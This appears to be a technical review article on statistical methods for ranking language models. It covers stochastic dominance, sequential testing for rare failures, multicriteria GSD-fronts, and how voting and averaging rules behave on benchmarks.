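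Suppose X sometimes scores 0, Y never does, and the tester bets nearly everything on that difference. Each zero from X nearly doubles the tester's money, so five zeros are enough to pass $20. If X scores 0 on 10% of tasks, reaching five takes about 50 tasks. If it scores 0 on 1 in 10,000, reaching five takes about 50,000. Sequential testing saves effort when the difference between models is large, but it does not make rare failures easier to find.

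In the main comparison with older tests, Y's scores were uniform between 0 and 1. X's distribution was the same, except that half of the scores below 0.2 were changed to 0. The new test rejected "X dominates Y" after 116.7 observations on average, compared with 126.0 for the fastest of three older tests. The older tests were that fast only because they were checked repeatedly, which raised their false-alarm rates well above 5% when the null was true, while the new test's stayed below 5%. Other sequential tests, designed for estimating whole distributions, needed between 390 and 3,800 observations.

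A rejection here means that Y has some advantage over X, which is weaker than dominance. Arnold and colleagues prove that no single e-variable, the one-step version of an e-process, can build evidence for dominance whenever it holds. E-variables can do so over a restricted range of scores if there is a minimum difference at each score. If there are finitely many possible scores, the tester runs one e-process per score and waits until the smallest e-process is large enough. Sequential tests for almost dominance remain an open problem.

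### Choosing the tasks

Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose X fails on 6% of 1,000 prompts and Y on 4%. With separate prompts, the standard error of the 2-point difference is 0.97 points. If the models share prompts and Y fails only where X also fails, the standard error drops to 0.44 points. The analysis has to keep both models' scores on each prompt together, for example by resampling prompts with their pairs of scores. The basic Barrett–Donald test assumes independent samples, but Arnold and colleagues' test allows any dependence between the two models. Their test still assumes that successive pairs are independent draws from the same distribution, so a tester should shuffle a benchmark that is sorted by topic.

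Running each prompt several times shows how much a model's results vary between attempts, but attempts at the same prompt are not independent. If their results have a correlation of ρ, k attempts at one prompt carry roughly as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent prompts. With 1,000 prompts, 30 attempts each and ρ = 0.2, the 30,000 attempts are worth about 4,400 independent ones. The rare-failure limit is then about 1 in 1,500, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent attempts would give. If the model never failed, ρ for failures cannot be estimated from the data, so the cautious choice is to count only the 1,000 prompts.

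Related prompts cause the same problem. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. If results within each project had a correlation of 0.1, the 500 tasks would give a deployer with a different project about as much information as 100 independent ones. That deployer should bootstrap by resampling whole projects, but 12 is very few for this method.

### Many models and imperfect judges

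Twenty models make 190 pairs, or 380 possible claims that one model dominates another. If each claim is tested at the 5% level, some tests will probably give false results. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and Ulmer and colleagues' software applies it by default. Nitsure and colleagues also adjust their confidence levels before combining all the pairwise results. For an e-process, the correction raises the target from $20 to $7,600, but because the money grows exponentially, reaching the higher target takes only about three times as long. The rare-failure bound needs a smaller correction, rising from 3/n to about 6/n to hold for all twenty models at once.

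Lee and Whang's package can also test the whole group of models at once. The null hypothesis is that at least one model dominates another, so rejecting it shows that none dominates any other.

Errors by the judge matter most in the tail because real failures are rare there. If a model fails on 1 task in 10,000 and an AI judge wrongly marks 1 good answer in 1,000 as a failure, 30,000 tasks will produce about 3 real failures and 30 false ones. People can check those 33 answers in an afternoon. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers that passed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, a run of n tasks with no failures flagged puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 6/n instead of 3/n.

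An imperfect judge can still provide evidence that one model does not dominate another, provided it treats both models alike and is never more likely to give a high mark to a worse answer than to a better one. Under those conditions, if X first-order dominates Y in true quality, it also does so in the judge's scores. Convincing evidence that X does not dominate Y in the judge's scores is therefore also convincing evidence that X does not dominate Y in true quality. But dominance in the judge's scores does not establish dominance in true quality. For example, a judge that gave a 6 to every answer worth 6 or less would make B appear to dominate A, because B's zero would become a 6. A judge that favours one model's style can create a false appearance of dominance or hide real dominance.

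### When the mix of prompts changes

A deployer's prompts rarely come in the same proportions as a benchmark's. Suppose X scores 8 on every coding task and 4 on every legal task, while Y scores 3 and 5. X first-order dominates Y as long as at most half the tasks are legal. If 90% are legal, neither model dominates, and Y has the higher mean, 4.8 to 4.4.

If X dominates Y within every type of prompt, however, it dominates Y in any mix of those types. Within each type, F_X is no higher than F_Y at any score, so its weighted average across types is no higher either. Arnold and colleagues prove the corresponding property for first-order dominance, and the same argument works for second-order dominance if average shortfalls replace F_X and F_Y. The result also holds for almost dominance by the area ratio if every type meets the same threshold, because the same evaluators then prefer X on every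 type.

To establish this, a tester needs to reject non-dominance separately for each type. Testing several types requires no correction, for the same reason as testing several scores, but each type needs enough prompts of its own. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts might include only ten about drug doses. Even if a model gets all ten right, its failure rate on dose questions could be as high as 26%, and a hospital might ask mostly questions of that type. Reweighting also cannot help with a type of prompt the benchmark leaves out.

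## How are models compared on several criteria at once?

So far, each model has had one score per task. A deployer may instead score models on several criteria, such as correctness, speed and offensiveness. Evaluators can then disagree about how much each criterion matters as well as about risk. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) describes three obstacles to such comparisons. Two criteria can conflict on the same task, the better model on one task can be the worse one on the next, and the tasks are only a sample.

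### Why the Pareto front excludes few models

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Evaluators who want more of every criterion can ignore the models outside the front, however they weight the criteria.

Often, hardly any models are beaten by another model on every criterion. Suppose twelve models are ranked in random order on each of eight unrelated criteria. The probability that a given model beats another on all eight is 1/256. There are 132 ordered pairs of models, so we would expect only about 0.5 cases of one model beating another on every criterion. With two criteria, we would expect 33.

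Real criteria usually overlap, which makes dominance more common, but they can still conflict a great deal. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, scored 354 combinations of a language model and its decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. The criteria were coherence, diversity and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. Very few of the 124,962 ordered pairs showed clear dominance. Typically, one combination was better on one criterion, such as coherence, and worse on another, such as diversity.

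Pareto dominance is even rarer if it has to hold on every task. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way for collections of datasets, so a model can't dominate a rival that beats it on even one criterion on one dataset.

### Generalized stochastic dominance

Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) compares distributions of results rather than comparing results task by task. As before, X dominates Y if X's mean utility is at least as high as Y's under every utility function in a class, but each function now takes all the criteria as inputs.

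The class depends on what kind of criteria they are. An ordinal criterion, such as slow, medium or fast, gives only an order. A numerical criterion, such as accuracy, also gives differences, so a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 is as large as one from 0.8 to 0.9. Jansen and colleagues put both kinds of information into a structure called a preference system. A utility function is compatible with it under two conditions:

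1. If one result is at least as good as another on every criterion, its utility is at least as high.
2. One improvement is worth at least as much as another if it is at least as large on every numerical criterion and covers at least the same range on every ordinal one. Going from slow to fast covers going from slow to medium.

Their 2024 paper illustrates the method with three classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories). Each cell gives a classifier's accuracy and training speed on one dataset.

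| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.80, medium | 0.90, fast | 0.95, slow |
| Classifier 2 | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Classifier 3 | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Classifier 2 Pareto-dominates Classifier 1. Classifiers 2 and 3 each win on some dataset, so both are on the Pareto front.

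If the four datasets are equally likely, we can match Classifier 3's results, read from left to right, with Classifier 2's, read from right to left. Classifier 3 is better in the first pair, with 0.99 against 0.96 at the same speed, and the other three pairs are ties. Classifier 3 therefore dominates Classifier 2 and is the only classifier left undominated.

This is the pairing argument for first-order dominance, and it doesn't use the sizes of the differences in accuracy. Sizes would matter if Classifier 3 scored 0.74 on dataset 4 instead of 0.75. It would then be 0.03 ahead in one match and 0.01 behind in another, both at slow speed, so first-order dominance would fail. Classifier 3 would still dominate under GSD, because by the second condition the larger gain is worth at least as much as the smaller loss.

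### Numerical criteria and risk

The second condition has a consequence that matters to anyone worried about rare failures. Two improvements that raise accuracy by the same amount and change speed in the same way must have the same value. If every accuracy can occur at every speed, the only utility functions that satisfy this have the form

k × accuracy + v(speed)

where k is positive and v rises with speed. X then dominates Y exactly when its mean accuracy is at least as high and its speeds are at least as good at every quantile. In other words, every evaluator in the class is risk-neutral about accuracy.

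Suppose the scores from 0 to 10 in the running example are the only criterion. If they count as numerical and every score can occur, utility must be a straight line, so GSD ranks by mean and puts B first despite its zero. If they count as ordinal, GSD becomes first-order dominance and leaves A and B incomparable. Labelling the scores "numerical" therefore describes the data and also fixes the evaluator's attitude to risk. GSD has no setting in between that corresponds to second-order dominance.

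### Checking dominance with a linear program

A computer can check GSD by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, instead of listing the utility functions. The utility of each observed result is an unknown, and the two conditions are written as inequalities. The computer then finds the smallest possible value of X's mean utility minus Y's. If that minimum is zero or more, X dominates Y.

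Suppose a benchmark covers only models A and B, whose scores count as numerical. The scores that occur are 0, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Fix the utility of 0 at 0 and the utility of 9 at 1. The four one-point steps from 5 to 9 must all have the same value, h, so the utility of 5 is 1 − 4h. The step from 0 to 5 is longer than the one from 5 to 9, so it is worth at least 4h, which means that h is at most 1/8. B's mean utility minus A's works out as

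(14h − 1)/10

This ranges from −0.1 at h = 0 to 0.075 at h = 1/8. Neither model dominates the other, because the data don't limit how bad a zero is.

Adding model C, which has one score of 4, determines h. The step from 4 to 9 is five points, the same as the step from 0 to 5, so the two must have equal value. That gives 5h = 1 − 4h, or h = 1/9. The difference is then about 0.056 in B's favour, so B dominates A, although neither model's scores have changed. This can happen with Jansen and colleagues' method because they use the results of all the classifiers under comparison to set up the inequalities. A benchmark could avoid the problem by including every possible score from the start, but that would make everyone risk-neutral.

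The 2023 paper also lets a tester require that every improvement be worth at least some minimum amount. With a minimum of 1/14 of the whole scale, B would rank at least as high as A even without model C. Like the threshold in almost dominance, the minimum excludes evaluators who hardly care about some of the improvements, and someone has to choose it.

Larger problems are slow to solve. The second condition compares pairs of pairs of results, so the number of inequalities can grow with the fourth power of the number of distinct results. Testing for significance also requires solving the program again for each resample.

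### The GSD-front

The GSD-front is the set of models that no other model dominates under GSD. Jansen and colleagues prove that every model in the GSD-front is also in the Pareto front, so the GSD-front never leaves more models to choose from than the Pareto front does.

A model can be undominated without being potentially best, although they describe all members of the front as potentially optimal. Suppose three models have mean scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two numerical criteria. Neither of the first two dominates the third. For any weights that sum to 1, at least one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 5, while the third scores 4. The third model is therefore on the front, but no evaluator in the class would choose it.

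Jansen and colleagues tried the method on 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning results. They compared seven standard classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Because the times depend on the computer, they sorted the times into ordered groups. All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, but only random forest, a single decision tree and k-nearest neighbours were on the sample's GSD-front. The decision tree dominated the other four, including gradient boosting.

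That result is odd, because it requires the tree's mean accuracy to be at least as high as gradient boosting's, and gradient boosting is usually more accurate. Jansen and colleagues checked OpenML's figures and confirmed it. They also point out that OpenML's users upload results with varying settings, which makes the collection less representative. The front may therefore reflect the choice of uploads more than the classifiers themselves.

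The null hypothesis of their significance test is that at least one rival dominates the classifier. Rejecting it means rejecting dominance by each rival separately, with no correction for multiple tests. A second version identifies the largest group of rivals for which dominance can be rejected, and divides the permitted error rate by the number of rivals.

For the support vector machine, the second version ruled out four of six rivals at the 5% level, and would have done so even if 7 of the 80 datasets had come from an arbitrary other source. The finding is modest because it shows only that, for each of those four rivals, some evaluator in the class prefers the support vector machine, and this need not be the same evaluator each time. When Jansen and colleagues treated accuracy as ordinal too, which reduces GSD to first-order dominance, no pair gave a significant result. The method's extra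 power here therefore came from assuming risk neutrality about accuracy.

A second experiment compared a new classifier, based on compressed sets of rules, with five established ones on 62 datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. The criteria were ordinary accuracy, accuracy with noisy inputs, and accuracy with noisy labels, with the last two treated as ordinal. None of the five tests was significant, even without a correction for multiple testing. The experiment could not rule out that an older classifier dominates the new one, so whether the new one belongs on the front is unresolved.

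### Combining the metrics first

In an early application of dominance to language models, Nitsure and colleagues instead merged the metrics into one score per answer before testing for dominance. Their main dataset, Mix-Instruct, has 5,000 test items with answers from 12 models. Most of the eight metrics measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer.

The metrics have different scales, so Nitsure and colleagues replaced each value with its percentile among all the models' answers. They then took a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles, which they call a portfolio:

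R = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F₈^λ₈

Each F is the answer's percentile on one metric, and the weights λ sum to 1. With two equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 90th percentile on one and the 10th on the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, while an answer at the 50th on both scores 0.50. A bad result on one metric therefore lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average.

But percentiles don't show how bad a result is. Twelve models produce 60,000 answers, and the lowest gets a percentile of 1/60,000 whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next one. An evaluator who is risk-averse about the portfolio is averse to low rankings among these answers, which may not match the harm the answers would do. The portfolio also requires a choice of weights, which GSD avoids.

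A second version of the portfolio accounts for how the metrics vary together. It scores each answer by the share of all answers that are worse on all eight metrics. Few answers are worse on all eight, so this version needs more data. It also took about 1.5 hours to compute, compared with 0.87 seconds for the first.

### From pairwise tests to a ranking

To rank more than two models, Nitsure and colleagues use relative dominance. For each model, they average its squared violation ratios against all the others, and the model with the lowest average ranks first. The first-order version gives this for the running example:

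| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.11 | – | 0.39 |
| B | 0.64 | – | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.60 | – | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The order is A, D, B, C, with no gaps. D ranks above B even though B has the lower ratio (0.43 against 0.57) when the two are compared directly. A benchmark with only those two models would have ranked B first.

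Nitsure and colleagues test the difference in averages for every pair of models, using a bootstrap to estimate its variability. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs, then rank the models by how many of these tests each one wins (their Borda count). This turns the partial order back into a total ranking. The final list doesn't show whether two neighbouring models differ clearly, are unresolved, or are incomparable.

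The 12 models are from 2023 or earlier and are now obsolete, but the results show how much the ranking rule can matter. The table gives the ranks of five of them.

| Rule | Open Assistant | Vicuna | ChatGLM | Flan-T5 | StableLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate on the portfolio | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Relative first-order dominance on the portfolio | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Relative second-order dominance on the portfolio | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
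| First-order rankings on each metric, then combined | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Relative second-order dominance on ChatGPT's scores | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

Flan-T5's drop from sixth place depends partly on how the researchers combined the metrics. When they ranked the models on each metric separately, Flan-T5 came eighth. Open Assistant came first under every rule. The rankings from fixed thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 on the second-order ratio differed only in the order of Dolly and Moss, in seventh and eighth place.

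For the last row, Nitsure and colleagues used ChatGPT's comparisons of the same answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The second-order portfolio rankings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75 with ChatGPT's ranking, and the win-rate ranking agreed with it less well. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking.

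### The toxicity test

Nitsure and colleagues also compared how often five open models produced toxic text. They used about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 nontoxic ones, and each model completed every prompt ten times. Perspective API, an automatic tool, rated the completions on six metrics, including insults, threats and profanity.

On the combined prompts, first- and second-order dominance gave identical rankings. When the tool rated only the completions, MPT 30B came first, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The two orders also mostly agreed on the separate prompt sets, but some differences were larger. For example, MPT 30B ranked first by first-order dominance and fourth by second-order dominance on the non-toxic prompts when the tool rated prompt and completion together and the researchers combined separate rankings for each metric.

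The combined ranking is harder to interpret than this agreement suggests. When the tool rated prompt and completion together, Falcon 40B came last on both the toxic and the non-toxic prompts under every rule, but it came second on the two sets combined. Exact dominance could not produce this reversal, because dominance on both sets carries over to any mixture of them. Relative dominance doesn't guarantee this, partly because pooling the prompts changes the gaps between quantiles that the squared ratios measure. The separate rankings look like the safer guide for a deployer whose users send both kinds of prompt.

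### Pairing answers on every metric

A portfolio can hide that a model does well on one metric only in answers where it does poorly on another. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares models without merging the metrics. Model X first-order dominates model Y on several metrics if we can pair X's answers with Y's so that X's answer is at least as good on every metric in every pair. The three-classifier example used this kind of pairing.

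With one metric, sorting both lists finds the best pairing. With several, there is no single way to sort, so the method searches for the pairing with the lowest total penalty, which is an optimal-transport problem. The penalty for a pair depends on how far Y's answer is ahead of X's on each metric. Dividing the lowest total by the corresponding total for gaps in both directions gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1.

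Estimating the best pairing directly takes a lot of data. The typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n answers and d metrics, so with nine metrics, halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many answers. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours spreading each answer over many partners. The error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many answers. However, the penalty makes the result an approximation of the true violation ratio, and a model that truly dominates may not get exactly zero.

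They tested the method on the same 12 models, this time with nine metrics. Its ranking came closest to the one based on ChatGPT's scores, and it needed fewer answers than the second version of the portfolio. They suggest the method does well because it captures how the metrics depend on one another.

A simpler explanation may be that the test ranked the models largely by their average scores, unless the metrics differed by many units. The cost function was log(1 + exp(0.2z)), where z is Y's lead on a metric. This equals 0.80 when Y leads by one unit, 0.69 when the two are level and 0.60 when X leads by one unit. Over small gaps it is almost a straight line, and with a straight-line cost every pairing has the same total, which depends only on the models' average scores. Like its predecessor, the test ends with a Borda count.

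### Keeping the gaps

In their 2024 study of text generation, Garces Arias and colleagues looked for a partial order of the methods and left it as a partial order. For each of 1,314 prompts from Wikipedia articles, they built a partial order in which one method ranks above another only if none of the three metrics contradicts it. They then used a measure called union-free generic depth to look for the most typical order.

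Depth works rather like a median. A partial order lies within a group of others if it includes every ranking they all share and each of its rankings appears in at least one of them. Its depth is the weighted probability that it lies within a group drawn at random from the observed orders, counting only certain minimal groups. The calculation grows so fast with the number of methods that the researchers applied it only to the top four in a Bradley–Terry model. All four used the same language model, Mistral 7B, with different decoding settings.

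The order with the greatest depth, 0.977, ranked none of the four above any other. The Bradley–Terry model had put them in a strict order, with strengths of 0.047, 0.037, 0.035 and 0.030, because it ranks any two items whose strengths differ at all.

The high depth is weaker evidence of incomparability than it seems. An order with no rankings lies within any group of orders that have no ranking in common, so a depth of 0.977 mainly means that randomly drawn prompts seldom share a ranking. That could be true even if one setting were better on average on all three metrics. The study compared results prompt by prompt, as the Pareto front does, and comparing whole distributions might have ranked some of the four settings.

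A later study by much the same group does compare distributions. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) used the GSD-front to ask whether any of five decoding strategies dominates human writing. They took 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews, each with one human continuation and five from Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of the researchers rated every text from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and their ratings served as two ordinal criteria. The third criterion was Q\*Text, a numerical score that combines coherence, diversity and perplexity.

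All five tests were significant at the 5% level, so the human text is on the front. The finding is fragile, because more than one prompt from a different source could overturn it. It also means only that no strategy beats human writing for every evaluator in the class, and human writing need not beat any of the strategies. Q\*Text also reintroduces some hidden weighting, because its developers tuned its weights to match human ratings.

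Few text-generation papers evaluate several criteria jointly. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share that do fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024, while the share that report several metrics one at a time rose from 83.9% to 88.0%.

### When models report different benchmarks

All the methods above need results for both models on every criterion, which public data rarely provide. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected the scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and found only 10.3% of the possible scores. At that rate, two configurations would share only one or two benchmarks if developers chose them at random.

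Lin and Lin solve this by giving up the partial order. For each benchmark, they fit a curve that relates its scores to a single scale of ability, which makes results on easy and hard benchmarks comparable. Every curve rises with ability, so the scale puts the models in the same order on every benchmark. If one model is better at law and another at coding, the scale still ranks one above the other.

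Such a scale depends on which benchmarks it includes. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks and weighted all benchmarks equally, models moved by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places.

Dominance does not have this problem, because an exact copy of a criterion adds no new condition. But it is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose X leads Y on every criterion, and someone adds ten new benchmarks that measure the same ability with independent errors. If X's true lead on each is one standard error, there is an 82% chance that Y will score higher on at least one, in which case X will no longer Pareto-dominate Y in the published results.

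## Can voting or averaging settle the disagreement?

Dominance ranks two models only when every evaluator in the class agrees, so it leaves some pairs unranked. A leaderboard that must rank every model can average the evaluators' utilities or let the evaluators vote. Either method can rank these pairs, but only by overriding some evaluators.

### Averaging utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for averaging in 1955. If the evaluators and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group adopts every preference that its members all share, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. Conversely, a sum with positive weights never reverses a unanimous preference. For example, a weighted sum of concave functions is concave, so averaging risk-averse evaluators never contradicts second-order dominance.

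The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying an evaluator's utility function by ten does not change their preferences, but it gives them ten times as much influence on the sum. The evaluators therefore need a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the ranking.

A risk-neutral evaluator prefers B to A, while an evaluator with a = 0.3 prefers A. If each utility function runs from 0 at a score of 0 to 1 at a score of 10, B leads by 0.0500 for the first evaluator and A leads by 0.0515 for the second, so A has the higher total utility. If the scale instead ends at 9, the highest score that either model obtained, the leads become 0.0556 and 0.0525, and B has the higher total. If the leaderboard sets its scale by the scores it has observed, adding model D, which has a 10, would therefore reverse the order of A and B.

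Another scale could make one extra point at a score of 7 equally valuable to both evaluators. A's lead would then count for 1.33 points and B's for 0.5. I can't see a reason in the scores to prefer any of these scales.

Benchmarks that average scores over tasks have a similar problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than progress on hard ones, even if all scores use the same range. Making some of a task's answer labels random also pulls every model's score towards chance, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order. In an average, this has the same effect as giving the task less weight. When Zhang and Hardt randomized labels in tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the order of its top models changed.

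### Arrow's theorem

Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only each voter's ranking. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the voters submit;
- it ranks X above Y if every voter does;
- its order for X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two;
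- no single voter always gets their way.

Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. One of their examples starts with nine tasks and three models, then adds a fourth model.

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

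Majority voting produces a cycle here. Model 1 beats Model 2 on six of the nine tasks, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five.

A leaderboard can avoid the cycle by using the mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over tasks. Models 1 and 2 then tie with 10 wins each. When Model 4 joins, however, Model 2 leads 19 wins to 16, although the order of the original three models hasn't changed on any task. (The paper reports 17 wins for Model 1, but the rankings add up to 16.) Model 4 is worse than Model 2 on every task, so it gives Model 2 nine extra wins and Model 1 only six. A developer could boost its own model in the same way by releasing a slightly weaker copy of it.

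The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. It produces the same ranking as the mean win rate, so it has the same weakness, as do Nitsure and colleagues' rankings.

Dominance avoids both faults. It never produces a cycle, and adding a model never changes the order of two others if the class of evaluators stays the same.

Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, looking for the irrelevant changes that would move each ranking furthest. The more the models' relative performance varied from task to task, the more the ranking could move.

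### How often do votes fail on a real benchmark?

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for these failures in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters.

On formal logic, three metrics ranked three older models like this:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
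| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. The researchers found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. The problem is less serious than this suggests, because a subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle among any three models.

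They then ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and added one more model. In 44 subjects, an addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus.

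Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may be more orderly. In 1948 Duncan Black identified one such pattern, single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting has no cycles when rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

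Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 settings, each combining a set of models with a set of metrics. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. That share fell to an average of 30% when the researchers broke ties at random. The condition held in 99% of settings with only accuracy metrics, but in 33% of those that included time or length.

Single-peakedness guarantees a majority ranking without cycles, but such a ranking can also occur without it, so majority voting succeeded more often than these figures suggest. It gave a ranking without cycles in 93.7% of all cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share fell to 80.8%. These results support total rankings mainly for metrics that measure nearly the same thing, where there was little disagreement to settle.

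A majority vote can produce a ranking without cycles that is still a poor guide because, like a win rate, it ignores the size of each difference. On questions about human ageing, the rankings were single-peaked, but majority voting placed GPT-3.5 above a version of GPT-4 that was 9.4 percentage points more accurate. GPT-3.5 won on the other two metrics, by 0.09 seconds and about a hundredth of a byte.

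Majority voting gave a complete ranking on 40 of the 80 OpenML datasets used in the GSD-front study. Where there is no complete ranking, the researchers suggest checking whether one model beats every other, which was true on another 21 datasets. If no model does, they suggest choosing from the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

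### Voting on attitudes to risk

These counts don't show how often majority voting would produce a cycle among evaluators with different attitudes to risk, but theory gives a partial answer. If evaluators are ordered from least to most risk-averse, and the preferred model in each pair changes at most once along that order, then majority voting among an odd number of evaluators has no cycles and gives the same ranking as the median evaluator. Gans and Smart (1996) showed in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences* that many earlier conditions for a stable majority vote imply this condition or are equivalent to it.

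To prove this, suppose the median evaluator prefers X to Y. The switch point then lies on one side of the median evaluator, and everyone on the other side also prefers X. Together with the median evaluator, they form a majority.

In the running example, every pair of models has at most one switch point for evaluators with exponential utility. Suppose five such evaluators have a = 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. The switch point between A and B is a = 0.126, so A beats B by three votes to two. B beats both D and C by three to two, and D beats C by four to one. The majority ranking is A, B, D, C, which is the same as the median evaluator's. If that evaluator's a were 0.1 instead of 0.15, B would come first. Raising the most cautious evaluator's a from 0.5 to 5 would not change the majority ranking.

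The same result applies to tests that penalise wrong answers. When evaluators score models by c − Lw, the order of any two models switches at most once as the penalty L rises. AA-Omniscience's net score sets L to 1, so it gives the majority ranking for any odd-sized group whose median penalty is 1. If the median were 10, Gemini 4 Argon would move from a tie for third to first among the four models compared earlier.

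### Two switch points

A second switch point can appear when one model is steady but occasionally collapses and its rival is erratic but never collapses. Suppose three new models attempt twelve tasks:

- J scores 0 once and 6 eleven times;
- K scores 3 six times and 9 six times;
- N scores 4 twice and 5 ten times.

Evaluators with little aversion to risk prefer K because its mean score is higher, 6.0 against 5.5. Moderately cautious evaluators prefer J because it usually scores 6, while K scores 3 half the time. Very cautious evaluators prefer K because J sometimes scores 0. With exponential utility, the preference switches from K to J at risk aversion a = 0.231 and back to K at a = 0.366.

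Now let three evaluators vote. The table gives each one's certainty equivalents.

| Model | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5.34 | 4.83 | 4.10 |
| K | 5.56 | 4.80 | 4.29 |
| N | 4.83 | 4.81 | 4.79 |

K beats J by two votes to one, J beats N, and N beats K. This cycle is fragile because the median evaluator's three values lie within 0.03 of one another, and I would not expect a real benchmark to detect such small differences. But even without N, the median evaluator prefers J to K while the majority prefers K, so a majority vote doesn't always match the median evaluator's preference.

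Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, found the condition that rules out a second switch point for every possible pair of score distributions. If the group has a least and a most cautious member, everyone's utility function must be equivalent to a mixture of those two members' functions, with the weight shifting steadily from one to the other. Exponential utilities don't have this form. The researchers note that the result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, because if an evaluator in the middle must agree whenever both extremes agree, that evaluator's preferences must be a combination of theirs.

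This condition is demanding, but it needs to hold only for the pairs of models a leaderboard lists. If the cumulative curves of two models cross at most once, as those of A and B do, the preferred model changes at most once along any scale that orders evaluators by risk aversion. The curves of J and K cross twice, so this result does not apply to them.

A vote is most useful when a group has to share one model, as a hospital's departments might. Readers of a public leaderboard can each choose their own model, so a deployer with a = 0.5 has no obvious reason to adopt B just because the median reader prefers it.

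### Lotteries over models

Another response to a cycle is to choose a model at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that the chosen model does at least as well, on average, as any fixed rival in head-to-head votes. In Zhang and Hardt's three-model cycle, the probabilities are 5/9 for Model 1, 1/9 for Model 2 and 3/9 for Model 3. Adding Model 4 broke the tie in mean win rates, but it does not change these probabilities.

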